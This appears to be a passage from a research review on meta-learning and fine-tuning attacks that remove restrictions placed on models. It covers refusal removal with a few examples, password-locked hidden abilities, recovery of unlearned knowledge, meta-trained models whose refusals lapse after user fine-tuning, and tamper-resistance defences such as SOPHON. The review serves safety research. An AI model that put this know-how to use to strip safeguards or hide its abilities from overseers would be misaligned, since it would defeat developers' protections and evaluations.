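A handful of examples can fit more than one task. If all the photographs labelled "yes" show smiling people in hats, the label could depend on the smile, the hat or both. MAML produces only one of these answers, with no indication that the others also fit.

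Finn, Xu and Levine (2018), in *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, replaced the single starting point with a normal distribution over starting points, which has a learned mean μ and a learned variance for each parameter. Adapting to a new task takes three steps:

1. Move μ by a gradient step on the support set.
2. Add random noise with the learned variance.
3. Fine-tune from there on the same support set, as in MAML.

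Repeating steps 2 and 3 with fresh noise gives a different adapted model each time. They named the method PLATIPUS.

Meta-training has to find out how much noise each parameter should get. Ideally it would maximise the probability that the adapted models assign to the right answers on the query set, but this would mean averaging over every possible starting point. The method therefore maximises a quantity that is never larger than the true log-probability, known as a variational lower bound:

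log p(query answers) ≥ E_q[log p(query answers | φ) + log p(θ)] + H(q)

Here φ is the adapted parameters, p(θ) is the learned distribution of starting points, and q is a second distribution that the training procedure works out from the query answers. E_q is the average over starting points drawn from q, and H(q) is the entropy of q, which measures how spread out it is. In the full version, the learned distribution also depends on the support set, and maximising the bound means minimising, for each task,

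L(φ; query set) + KL(q(θ | query set) ‖ p(θ | support set))

The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. Minimizing the query loss makes the adapted models more accurate. Minimizing the KL term pulls p, the distribution available at test time when only the support set has labels, towards one based on the query labels. If the same support set could belong to several tasks, p has to stay wide enough to cover all of them.

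The main test used celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as wearing a hat. Each task was to recognise pictures with two particular attributes, but the five positive examples shared three attributes, so three pairs explained them equally well. The researchers sampled several models and matched each one to the pair it fitted best. "Coverage" is the average number of pairs, out of three, that were matched to at least one model.

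| Method | Accuracy (%) | Coverage (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 89.0 | 1.00 |
| MAML with noise added to the gradient | 84.3 | 1.89 |
| PLATIPUS, low weight on the KL term | 88.3 | 1.59 |
| PLATIPUS, higher weight on the KL term | 87.8 | 1.94 |

PLATIPUS found almost twice as many explanations as MAML with no clear loss of accuracy, given margins of error of one to two points. Adding plain noise found nearly as many as PLATIPUS but produced worse models, so the variational training seems to matter mainly because it directs the noise where it does no harm. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that the variance does not depend on the examples, so the method's uncertainty estimates may be wrong when some tasks are much more ambiguous than others.

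*Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2018) adapts several copies of the model, called particles, together instead of learning a distribution. Each particle follows a mixture of its own gradient and those of nearby particles, plus a term that pushes the particles apart so that they do not all end up the same. With one particle, adaptation reduces to MAML. The outer loop adjusts the starting points to minimize a "chaser loss", which is the distance between the particles after ordinary adaptation and a second set trained a little longer with the query data included. On sine waves with few training tasks, MAML and an ensemble of independent MAML models overfitted badly, while Bayesian MAML was more accurate with the same number of particles. On MiniImagenet, ten particles did slightly worse than five. Memory and computation grow with the number of particles, so for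 images Kim and colleagues shared the feature layers and duplicated only the final classifier.

### How a few altered examples mislead a model

A model that learns from very few examples depends heavily on each of them. Xu, Li and colleagues studied this with MAML on MiniImagenet in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (2020). Each task had 25 training images, and an attacker with full knowledge of the model could change a few of them so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. The test images were unchanged.

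With one adaptation step and unaltered training images, MAML scored 63.3%. Altering one image lowered accuracy to 48.2%, and altering ten lowered it to 16.2%, which is below the 20% expected from guessing and the 23.4% of a network fine-tuned from random parameters. Adding random noise of the same size to ten images lowered accuracy only to 62.2%. More adaptation reduced the damage somewhat. With ten steps, altering one image lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 56.6%. These figures cover only tasks that MAML had already learned reasonably well. The damage was smaller on Omniglot, where accuracy fell from 99.0% to 96.2% with one altered image and to 61.4% with ten.

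Xu and colleagues also attacked SNAIL and prototypical networks, which do not adapt by gradient descent, and both lost accuracy. The weakness therefore does not come from MAML's gradient steps alone. But the 2020 experiments did not include a conventionally pretrained and fine-tuned model, so they do not show that meta-learning made the problem worse. Later work found a similar weakness in models that adapt to incoming data during use, and *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) uses meta-learning to construct the misleading inputs.

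### What the variants could offer an attacker

The papers that introduced these methods did not apply them to restricted models, so the methods' value for removing restrictions is inferred from how the algorithms work.

Online meta-learning might make each restriction easier to remove than the one before. An attacker who had already removed several restrictions could treat each removal as a past task and learn a starting point from all of them. The attacker would hope for the same fall in data requirements as in the coloured-digit experiment.

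An attacker who tried to use MAML to remove restrictions faster would face several obstacles. A MAML starting point is a complete set of parameters for one network, and the attacker wants the abilities stored in a particular model's parameters. A starting point learned on one model would be of little use for an unrelated one. The restrictions would also need to share structure, which narrow unlearned subjects may not. Refusals of different requests may well share it, but then removing one could remove most of the others too, leaving little to speed up. Finally, the CIFAR-100 advantage disappeared with enough data.

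Probabilistic and Bayesian MAML could give an attacker with a few ambiguous examples several candidate models, but the attacker would have to recognise the right one. In the celebrity-photograph test, the researchers knew all three possible tasks and sorted the models by task. Someone trying to recover unlearned knowledge may not know the correct answers, and adding noise to the parameters cannot restore facts the model no longer contains. An attacker can more easily check whether a model has stopped refusing, but a few examples leave less doubt about that task.

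The 2020 fragility results also suggest that an attacker who relies on a handful of examples would do much worse if some of them were bad. This gives a developer little protection, because developers cannot normally alter an attacker's private data and random errors did little harm in the experiments.

### The search for a meta-learned attack

By October 2026, seven searches of the preprint server arXiv had found no study that used meta-learning to remove a restriction someone else had placed on a model. The searches covered meta-learned starting points, the MAML and Reptile algorithms, networks that generate adapters, and the recovery of erased concepts. They did not cover learned optimisers (networks trained to update other networks), news reports or the wider web.

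The closest study, *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025), examines what a dishonest publisher could do. The researchers meta-trained small language models to behave normally when published but stop refusing harmful requests once a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. The inner loop simulated the user's fine-tuning, and the outer loop favoured parameters that such fine-tuning would lead to the unwanted behaviour. The publisher did not need to know the user's data. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on four ordinary datasets, covering general instructions, programming, mathematics and medical questions. In the table, the refusal columns give the percentage of test attempts that got past the model's safeguards, and the last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before the user's fine-tuning.

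| Model | Safeguards failed, before fine-tuning | Safeguards failed, after fine-tuning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, original | 13.9 | 8.8–32.6 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, meta-trained | 14.2 | 51.5–93.0 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 4.4 | 11.0–42.7 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, meta-trained | 3.1 | 55.5–94.7 | 56.4 |

A safety test before release would hardly distinguish the meta-trained models from the originals, although the meta-trained models were worse at mathematics. The method was less reliable at making models insert advertisements, which appeared in 0.1% to 65.3% of responses, depending on the model and the user's dataset.

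This is good evidence that an outer loop can prepare a language model to lose its refusals quickly, but not that meta-learning speeds up the removal of another developer's restriction. The publisher already holds the parameters and could fine-tune the refusals away directly, so meta-learning adds only concealment. Gloaguen and colleagues also note that a meta-learned defence can fail when users fine-tune in ways its designer did not simulate, whereas a planted behaviour is a serious threat even if only a fair proportion of fine-tuning runs trigger it.

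Other attacks each share one element with the missing study. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) uses Reptile to learn a good starting point for altered images that mislead a model, but the model's parameters stay fixed. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) does change parameters, and recovers image classes that a network had supposedly unlearned. The attack works because images of a forgotten class can still form a cluster in the network's features, so a few examples are enough to locate the class. This fits the feature-reuse account of few-shot learning.

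Adapter generators are networks that output the weights of a LoRA adapter directly instead of training it step by step. According to *HyperSafe* (2026), earlier work generated adapters from a text description of a useful task. Safety researchers have so far used these generators and related tools to add or restore protection. *HyperSafe* generates a safety classifier for a fine-tuned model, *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) generates adapters for chosen safety policies, and *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) translates the weights of an adapter that has lost its refusals into a version with the refusals restored.

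On the defender's side, the survey *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025) describes SOPHON, a defence that uses MAML to simulate fine-tuning on a blocked task. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) uses first-order meta-learning to protect images from misuse by image generators. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) notes that most meta-learning seeks the best result after as few steps as possible, whereas a safeguard has to last for many more steps than its training simulated.

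The searches found no published attempts at such an attack, successful or not, so they don't show whether one would work. Researchers may have seen no need for it because ordinary fine-tuning already removes most unprotected restrictions, and people who strip safeguards for their own use have little reason to write papers. The missing evidence matters more for models with built-in resistance, because MAML helps most with tasks that a model adapts to slowly. Henderson and colleagues tested their self-destructing model against an adversary that ran 50 trials of ordinary fine-tuning to find the best settings. Their result does not show how well the defence would withstand an attacker who first meta-learned a better starting point.

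## How quickly ordinary fine-tuning undoes unprotected restrictions

Meta-learning would help an attacker only if it beat ordinary fine-tuning, which already removes restrictions quickly when nobody has tried to make them resistant to it. Fine-tuning on ten examples can remove most of a model's refusals, and a single good example can bring back most of an ability a developer has hidden. Teaching a model facts it never learned takes much more data.

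### Refusal training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They had Llama's weights but could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's service. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests, which covered 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the percentage of responses rated 5.

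| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

Fine-tuning on ten examples took five gradient steps for the Llama model and cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples. Ten examples could hardly have taught a model how to answer requests in 11 categories, so they mainly changed whether it would answer. Increasing the number of examples from 50 to 100 had little further effect.

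Screening the training data would not have stopped every such attempt. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that encouraged obedience but contained nothing harmful, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged them. Fine-tuning on them raised the harmfulness rate from zero to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for the Llama model. Mixing in safety examples worked better. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 91.8% to 23.0%.

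Newer models lose their refusals in much the same way. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) proposes a defence for models that write code, and also reports what happens without it. Across five undefended models, harmful fine-tuning cut the probability that a response would open with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. This measure covers only the opening words, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the answer was useful.

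### Harmless training data

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when the training data is harmless. Qi and colleagues trained the same two models for one pass over Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. The Llama model's rate rose from below 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly, even with the officially recommended settings. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 didn't lower it further.

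Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found larger losses from only 100 Alpaca examples. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both as released and after extra refusal training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe response. The last two show accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, before and after full fine-tuning.

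| Model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, full fine-tuning | Unsafe, LoRA | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 74.0 | 70.9 |
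| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 73.7 | 68.7 |

Extra refusal training reduced the starting unsafe rate to zero but gave little protection against full fine-tuning. LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters, did much less damage with 100 examples, but with 5,000 it raised the unsafe rate to 31–59% for the Llama models and 9–21% for the Qwen models.

The Llama models lost 20–25% of their original MMLU accuracy. This would exceed the 10% limit that Hossain and colleagues use, if that limit were applied to this test. The Qwen models lost 4–7%, which is within the limit, so their results are better evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can remove refusals while keeping the model competent.

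The fine-tuned models kept what they had learned about refusing. Guo and colleagues measured at each layer how strongly a model favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the signal for refusal still rose through the layers, but the one for compliance rose earlier and higher. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the unsafe rate back to zero. The model thus seems to keep both the ability to refuse and the ability to answer, and a little training in either direction determines whether it refuses or answers.

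Other researchers have found much smaller effects. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with LoRA on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety usually got worse in the first one or two passes over the data and then recovered. After training on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, the most accurate version of Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 6.9% of the questions, compared with 5.1% before. A small Qwen model became safer, with its harmful responses falling from 27.0% to 8.5%. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened the same Llama model's safety, though less than training on harmful data did.

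Part of the disagreement comes from how safety is measured. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer everything with a single letter, and that the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. After the mathematics training, their Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also found surprisingly large swings in safety scores after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Fine-tuning on harmless data is a hazard for developers who don't check their models afterwards, but its effect is hard to predict. An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune on harmful examples instead.

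### Abilities hidden behind a password

With refusal training, it is not always clear whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it again. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding the abilities themselves. They trained each model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In the programming tests, a model with seven billion parameters learned to write code as badly as one with a billion when the password was missing. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

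The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. One good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on the first three, but MMLU needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written solution carries more information than the letter of a correct option and is harder to memorise. They also found that many passes over the demonstrations worked best, so training on very little data could still take a fair number of steps.

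Models trained on one area of mathematics regained their ability in the others. On the multiple-choice questions, training on a single group of subjects usually led to good recovery, but the results varied. Recovery also spread between areas when the researchers had locked each one with a different password. This is direct evidence that removing one restriction can also remove restrictions on related areas, which would leave online meta-learning little to speed up.

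Fine-tuning failed to recover everything in three situations:

- The demonstrations were poor. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their own hidden level, however many examples they saw.
- The model could not imitate the demonstrations well. Performance at explaining coding mistakes never reached the level that the password gave, probably because the reference explanations differed from what the model itself would have written.
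- There were no demonstrations, only a way of marking answers right or wrong. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the programming ability, over runs that sampled tens of thousands of answers. It did badly on mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

These models may be easier to unlock than a real restricted model. The researchers had first trained the hidden ability to a high standard on exactly the tested task, which probably made it easy to recover. They also added the lock at the end, by fine-tuning, which often changes a model only superficially. To test whether this timing mattered, they trained very small models (18 million parameters) to apply simple functions to short strings of numbers. Models that learned the locked behaviour from the beginning took two to four times as much data to unlock as models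 locked afterwards, though the number of demonstrations was still small.

### Unlearned knowledge

Developers who use unlearning want the knowledge to be gone, so a test has to rule out the possibility that fine-tuning simply teaches it again. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, did this by fine-tuning unlearned models on related text that did not contain the answers. Their main unlearning method was gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step:

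θ ← θ + α∇L(θ)

where L is the loss on the text that the model should forget. Each step makes that text less probable.

In one test, researchers used 200 questions and answers about ten invented authors. For each author, they set aside every question that mentioned one book and fine-tuned the unlearned model on some of the others. After light unlearning, the model named the missing book more than 70% of the time. The title wasn't in the fine-tuning text, and because the author was invented, it wasn't in ordinary training data either, so it must have survived the unlearning. Longer unlearning made recovery harder, and fine-tuning for more than 40 steps made the results worse.

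Hu and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge with 70 questions from WMDP, removing the answer options and having GPT-4 rate the models' written answers from 1 to 10. The relearning text was general background on the subject, which they checked for direct answers. The average rating was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent, and relearning raised it to 6.2. When the unlearning used LoRA, three methods cut the rating from 5.9 to between 1.0 and 1.7, and relearning raised it to between 5.1 and 5.2 for all three.

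These ratings are weaker evidence than the results for the invented authors. Gradient ascent had left the model producing garbled text on the subject, so the ratings may have risen partly because it could write sentences again. A highly rated answer can also be wrong. The results depended on the test, too. With RMU, the successor to CUT, relearning easily restored multiple-choice answers, but Hu and colleagues could not get the model to complete sentences effectively.

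A smaller experiment suggests how training on text that lacks the answer can restore the answer. The researchers made a language model memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" repeatedly appeared together, then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. They then retrained it on only the part of each list up to "Anthony". The table shows how often, in per cent, the model then produced the pair, with a column for each number of times the pair had appeared in the original data.

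| Relearning steps | Once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 48 |
| 17 | 0 | 23 | 97 | 100 |

Gradient ascent had made both names improbable without breaking the link between them. Once the model could produce "Anthony" again, it also produced "Mark", as long as the original link was strong. Unrelated text restored the pair much less often. After relearning on gibberish, the model produced it only 9% of the time.

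*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes most of the recovery to similar sentence structure and only a limited part to subject matter, which disputes the idea that a shared topic is what matters. Harmless relearning worked less well when the researchers made the sentence structures in the text to be forgotten less rigid. If this is right, some recoveries reflect the repetitive phrasing of benchmark questions as much as the knowledge itself. Either way, the answers come from the model, not the relearning text, so the unlearning methods had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

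### Knowledge left out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. Alongside their filtered models, they trained an unfiltered model of the same design and applied a suppression method called circuit breaking to it. Circuit breaking trains adapters so that activations on hazardous text point in a completely different direction from before, while activations on ordinary text stay the same. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking kept scores on the biology questions about as low as filtering did.

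They then fine-tuned all the models on the 24,453 scientific documents that accompany WMDP. Two passes used 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, and took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. They did this four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning better than the ones with circuit breaking, and the researchers estimate the advantage over earlier defences of that kind at more than tenfold. They cite nine studies in which fine-tuning undid existing defences within several hundred steps.

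The two approaches differed even more clearly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions did not change. One would expect this if circuit breaking had hidden knowledge that was still in the model and the filtered models lacked that knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many. The run used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and somebody who can do 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably do thousands more. Getting the data may still be the main obstacle, though nobody has established how good it would need to be.

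O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt supplies the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and included the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking did badly, so the two methods complement each other. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The researchers point out that a person who can already find the right document gains less from having a model read it.

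The unfiltered model was fairly weak, answering only about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. A more capable model might work out the missing facts from what it does know. The questions are also an imperfect measure. The researchers tried to strengthen the defence by adding documents with false information about biological threats, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the models had become better at guessing, since false documents should not teach correct facts.

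OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss before its release gives some further evidence from a larger model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model with reinforcement learning, using web browsing for biology tasks and hacking challenges for cybersecurity. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, so fine-tuning didn't supply everything it lacked. However, the result does not isolate the effect of filtering, because the model might have fallen short for other reasons.

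### The room left for a faster method

These studies used different models and measures, so their numbers can't be compared directly. The comparison of filtering with circuit breaking is the strongest evidence because the models had the same design and the same fine-tuning. Together with the password and relearning experiments, it supports the fairly firm conclusion that fine-tuning recovers suppressed knowledge quickly, often even when the training data doesn't contain it, but has to add absent knowledge piece by piece. This agrees with the feature-reuse account of few-shot learning.

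Meta-training could save at most a few steps and a few cents in removing refusals, because ordinary fine-tuning already does it with five gradient steps on ten examples. That is already few-shot adaptation, and about as long as a single inner loop in MAML.

Meta-learning has slightly more room to help with hidden abilities. In the password experiments, more training did not help where fine-tuning on demonstrations fell short, because the demonstrations were poor or the model could not copy them. A better starting point would not turn wrong answers into right ones. It might help with reinforcement learning if it led the model to occasionally produce a correct answer that could be rewarded, but Greenblatt and colleagues did not test this. Unlearned models recovered within a few dozen steps in the tests on invented authors and names, so speed was not the main obstacle there either. Recovery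 failed when the unlearning had gone deep or the relearning text was too different from what the model had forgotten.

Of the cases here, plain fine-tuning is slow enough for a faster method to matter only when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Meta-training on other scientific subjects might teach a model to learn from new documents in fewer passes, but it would not reduce the need for those documents, because training on other subjects does not supply the missing facts.

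## Defenders' own tests on image classifiers and image generators

In 2023 and 2024, several research groups used Henderson and colleagues' idea of simulating an attacker's fine-tuning in MAML's inner loop to protect image models. Their experiments covered more tasks and more kinds of attack than the earlier work on a small language model, and show more clearly where the protection failed.

### Non-transferable learning

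An older method does without the inner loop. Non-transferable learning, which dates from 2022, trains a classifier to do well on one collection of images (the source domain) and badly on another (the target domain). In the basic form that *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* gives, training minimises

L_source(θ) − λ L_target(θ)

where λ sets how much weight the second aim gets. One use is to protect intellectual property. The owner can make a classifier work only on images that carry a secret mark, so a stolen copy is useless without it. A developer who cannot name the target domain in advance distorts the source images and uses the results as a stand-in.

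Both losses measure only the model as released, so training does not prepare it for an attacker who trains it further. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) aimed to add this preparation in *SOPHON*.

### How SOPHON rehearses the attack

SOPHON has two objectives. "Intactness" means that the model should perform as well as before on its original task. "Non-fine-tunability" means that fine-tuning it on the restricted task should cost at least as much as training a new model from scratch, the same standard that Henderson and colleagues set. Together they give

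minimise −E[L_restricted(φ(θ))] + μ L_original(θ)

where φ is a fine-tuning procedure drawn at random from a range of them, E is the average over those procedures, and μ balances the two aims.

Deng and colleagues alternated ordinary training on the original task with a suppression phase that simulates attacks. In each simulated attack, they fine-tuned a copy of the model for 50 steps on restricted images and measured its loss on other restricted images after each step. They used the sum of these losses to update the starting parameters. Each attack used one of five learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², and one of five batch sizes, and either kept the model's final layer or started a new one. All the attacks used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Deng and colleagues ran 800 rounds on three Nvidia A100 chips and used the first-order approximation to save computation.

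Simply maximising the usual loss on the restricted task doesn't work well. For a classifier, that loss is −log p, where p is the probability given to the right class. Its gradient with respect to the right class's score has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. The steps therefore get larger as the suppression improves, and training never settles. In Deng and colleagues' trials, the loss fluctuated or became NaN (not a number).

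SOPHON therefore minimises −log(1 − p) on the restricted task. This loss also drives p down, but its gradient has size p, so the steps shrink as the model gets worse. An alternative loss pushes the model towards giving every class the same probability. It needs no labels and so blocks every classification task on the restricted images, whereas −log(1 − p) blocks only the task the labels describe. For instance, a developer who wants to stop a model from classifying faces by race could use −log(1 − p) and still allow other tasks on the same photographs.

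Image generators need a different replacement loss. Most of those discussed here are diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise in a picture so they can remove it. The usual loss is the mean squared error of that prediction. On restricted pictures, SOPHON instead trains the model to predict zero noise.

### SOPHON's results

The main test used CAFormer, an image classifier with 53.9 million parameters. Deng and colleagues trained it on ImageNette, ten easy classes from ImageNet, and made CIFAR-10, ten classes of animals and vehicles, the restricted task. They split the CIFAR-10 training images equally between the defender and the attacker. The attacker then made 20 passes over the data, or 5,000 steps, in one of three ways. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a network trained from scratch on the attacker's images reached 62.7%.

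| Model | ImageNette | CIFAR-10, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning everything | After training only a new final layer | After fine-tuning everything with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6 | 9.3 | 84.8 | 44.5 | 85.1 |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2 | 10.3 | 84.4 | 56.2 | 86.7 |
| SOPHON | 96.2 | 10.0 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 13.3 |

Non-transferable learning gave no protection once fine-tuning began, while SOPHON kept the model's accuracy near chance. All three models start near 10% accuracy, but the original does so only because its ten outputs stand for other classes.

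SOPHON also worked on the four other restricted classification tasks. CINIC and STL contain photographs of objects, and MNIST and SVHN contain digits. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and those in the last three columns were measured after 20 passes.

| Restricted task | SOPHON, before fine-tuning | Trained from scratch | Original, fine-tuned | SOPHON, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 62.7 | 84.9 | 14.3 |
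| CINIC | 10.0 | 51.3 | 74.4 | 8.8 |
| STL | 10.0 | 46.3 | 71.7 | 11.0 |
| MNIST | 8.9 | 98.4 | 99.0 | 11.8 |
| SVHN | 7.8 | 84.8 | 93.2 | 19.6 |

On SVHN, the score stayed at 19.6% from the first pass to the last in every run, which suggests that the network gave the same answer for every picture. With four other classifier designs, protected models finished at 11.9–18.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.9–84.6% for unprotected ones. Protection lowered the scores of all five designs on their original tasks by three to four percentage points.

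The sixth architecture was a diffusion model trained on small photographs of objects, and the restricted domains were two collections of faces. On one of them, CelebA, the model's error was 0.990 before fine-tuning, close to the score of 1 for a model that always predicts no noise. After 20 passes it was 0.705, still far above the 0.479 of a model trained from scratch. The error on the original object photographs rose only from 0.478 to 0.500. However, the error on faces was still falling when fine-tuning stopped, and Deng and colleagues don't report a longer run.

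The defenders did extend the classifier runs, and the protection weakened. Most of their tests used an optimiser called Momentum, but they also tried four others on CIFAR-10. With the three of these that adapt their step sizes, accuracy had begun to climb by the end of 20 passes, so the defenders added 30 more.

| Optimiser | From scratch, 20 passes | Original, 20 passes | SOPHON, 20 passes | SOPHON, 50 passes |
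|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2 | 85.0 | 10.6 | – |
| Nesterov | 62.6 | 84.9 | 10.4 | – |
| Adagrad | 64.2 | 84.6 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Adadelta | 64.4 | 87.3 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| Adam | 63.5 | 89.9 | 50.2 | 75.6 |

Deng and colleagues report that with Adam and Adadelta the attacker ended 10 to 13 percentage points above training from scratch, at about ten times the effort. That counts as a partial success for the attacker under SOPHON's own definition. An unfamiliar optimiser can't explain the result, because the inner loop used Adam in its simulated attacks. The more likely reason is that the real attacks were much longer. The simulated attacks lasted 50 steps, while 50 passes through the training data take about 12,500.

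Another of their results suggests that the model never lost the ability to tell the restricted classes apart. At the two lowest learning rates, fine-tuned SOPHON models scored about 1%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A classifier can be wrong that reliably only if it recognises the right class and avoids it. If so, the ability is still there but hidden, as in the password-locked language models, and further training could uncover it.

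Deng and colleagues tested their defence against attacks they chose themselves. Given the same data, steps and settings, the protected model learned far less than the unprotected one on several tasks and model designs, which shows that the defence had an effect. But such tests cannot establish how it would fare against someone who keeps changing the method until something works. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper similarly wrote that it was unclear how the results would carry over to untested ways of training.

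### SOPHON in other hands

*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* later tested SOPHON alongside four versions of non-transferable learning. It used a VGG-13 classifier and two domains, CIFAR and STL photographs of the same classes. The attacker fine-tuned on a tenth of the training data for up to 50 passes. For each method, the table shows the fine-tuning run that recovered the most accuracy on the restricted images.

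| Method | Restricted images, before | Restricted images, after | Permitted images, before | Permitted images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL (the original method) | 9.9 | 37.8 | 83.9 | 23.9 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 15.9 | 85.1 | 13.3 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 53.3 | 87.2 | 84.7 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 58.4 | 86.0 | 51.9 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 68.0 |

SOPHON, the only one of the five methods that simulates fine-tuning during training, had the highest accuracy on the restricted images after the attack. The attacked model also kept nearly all its accuracy on the permitted images. The low scores of NTL and CUTI-domain are less impressive than they look, because fine-tuning severely reduced those models' accuracy on both kinds of image.

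This result counts against SOPHON, but it isn't a repeat of the original experiment. The SOPHON model was weak even before any attack, scoring 69.5% on permitted images compared with 88.2% for an ordinary classifier. The benchmark trained each method for at most 50 passes, though it describes SOPHON as needing an extremely large number, and it chose each method's settings by performance before any attack. The restriction was also harder to impose because the permitted and restricted images showed the same kinds of object. SOPHON's resistance therefore seems to depend on careful and lengthy training, and a developer who follows the method without testing it by fine-tuning may get very little protection.

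The same benchmark includes attacks that use no labelled restricted data. TransNTL fine-tunes a model only on permitted images and slightly distorted copies of them. It works because these defences reduce a model's accuracy on distorted permitted images, and restoring that accuracy also restores the restricted ability. It raised accuracy on restricted images to 44.3% for NTL and to between 60.1% and 63.7% for the other four methods, including SOPHON. Attacks with unlabelled restricted images raised accuracy to 56.7% for SOPHON, whose inner loop had not simulated either kind of attack.

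### Obstructing chosen classes

SOPHON's attacker had thousands of labelled images. *Learning to Obstruct Few-Shot Image Classification over Restricted Classes* (Zheng, Yang and Yeh, 2024) considers attackers with only a few, the setting MAML was designed for. Its method modifies a pretrained network so that it is a poor starting point for learning the restricted classes but a good one for learning the rest.

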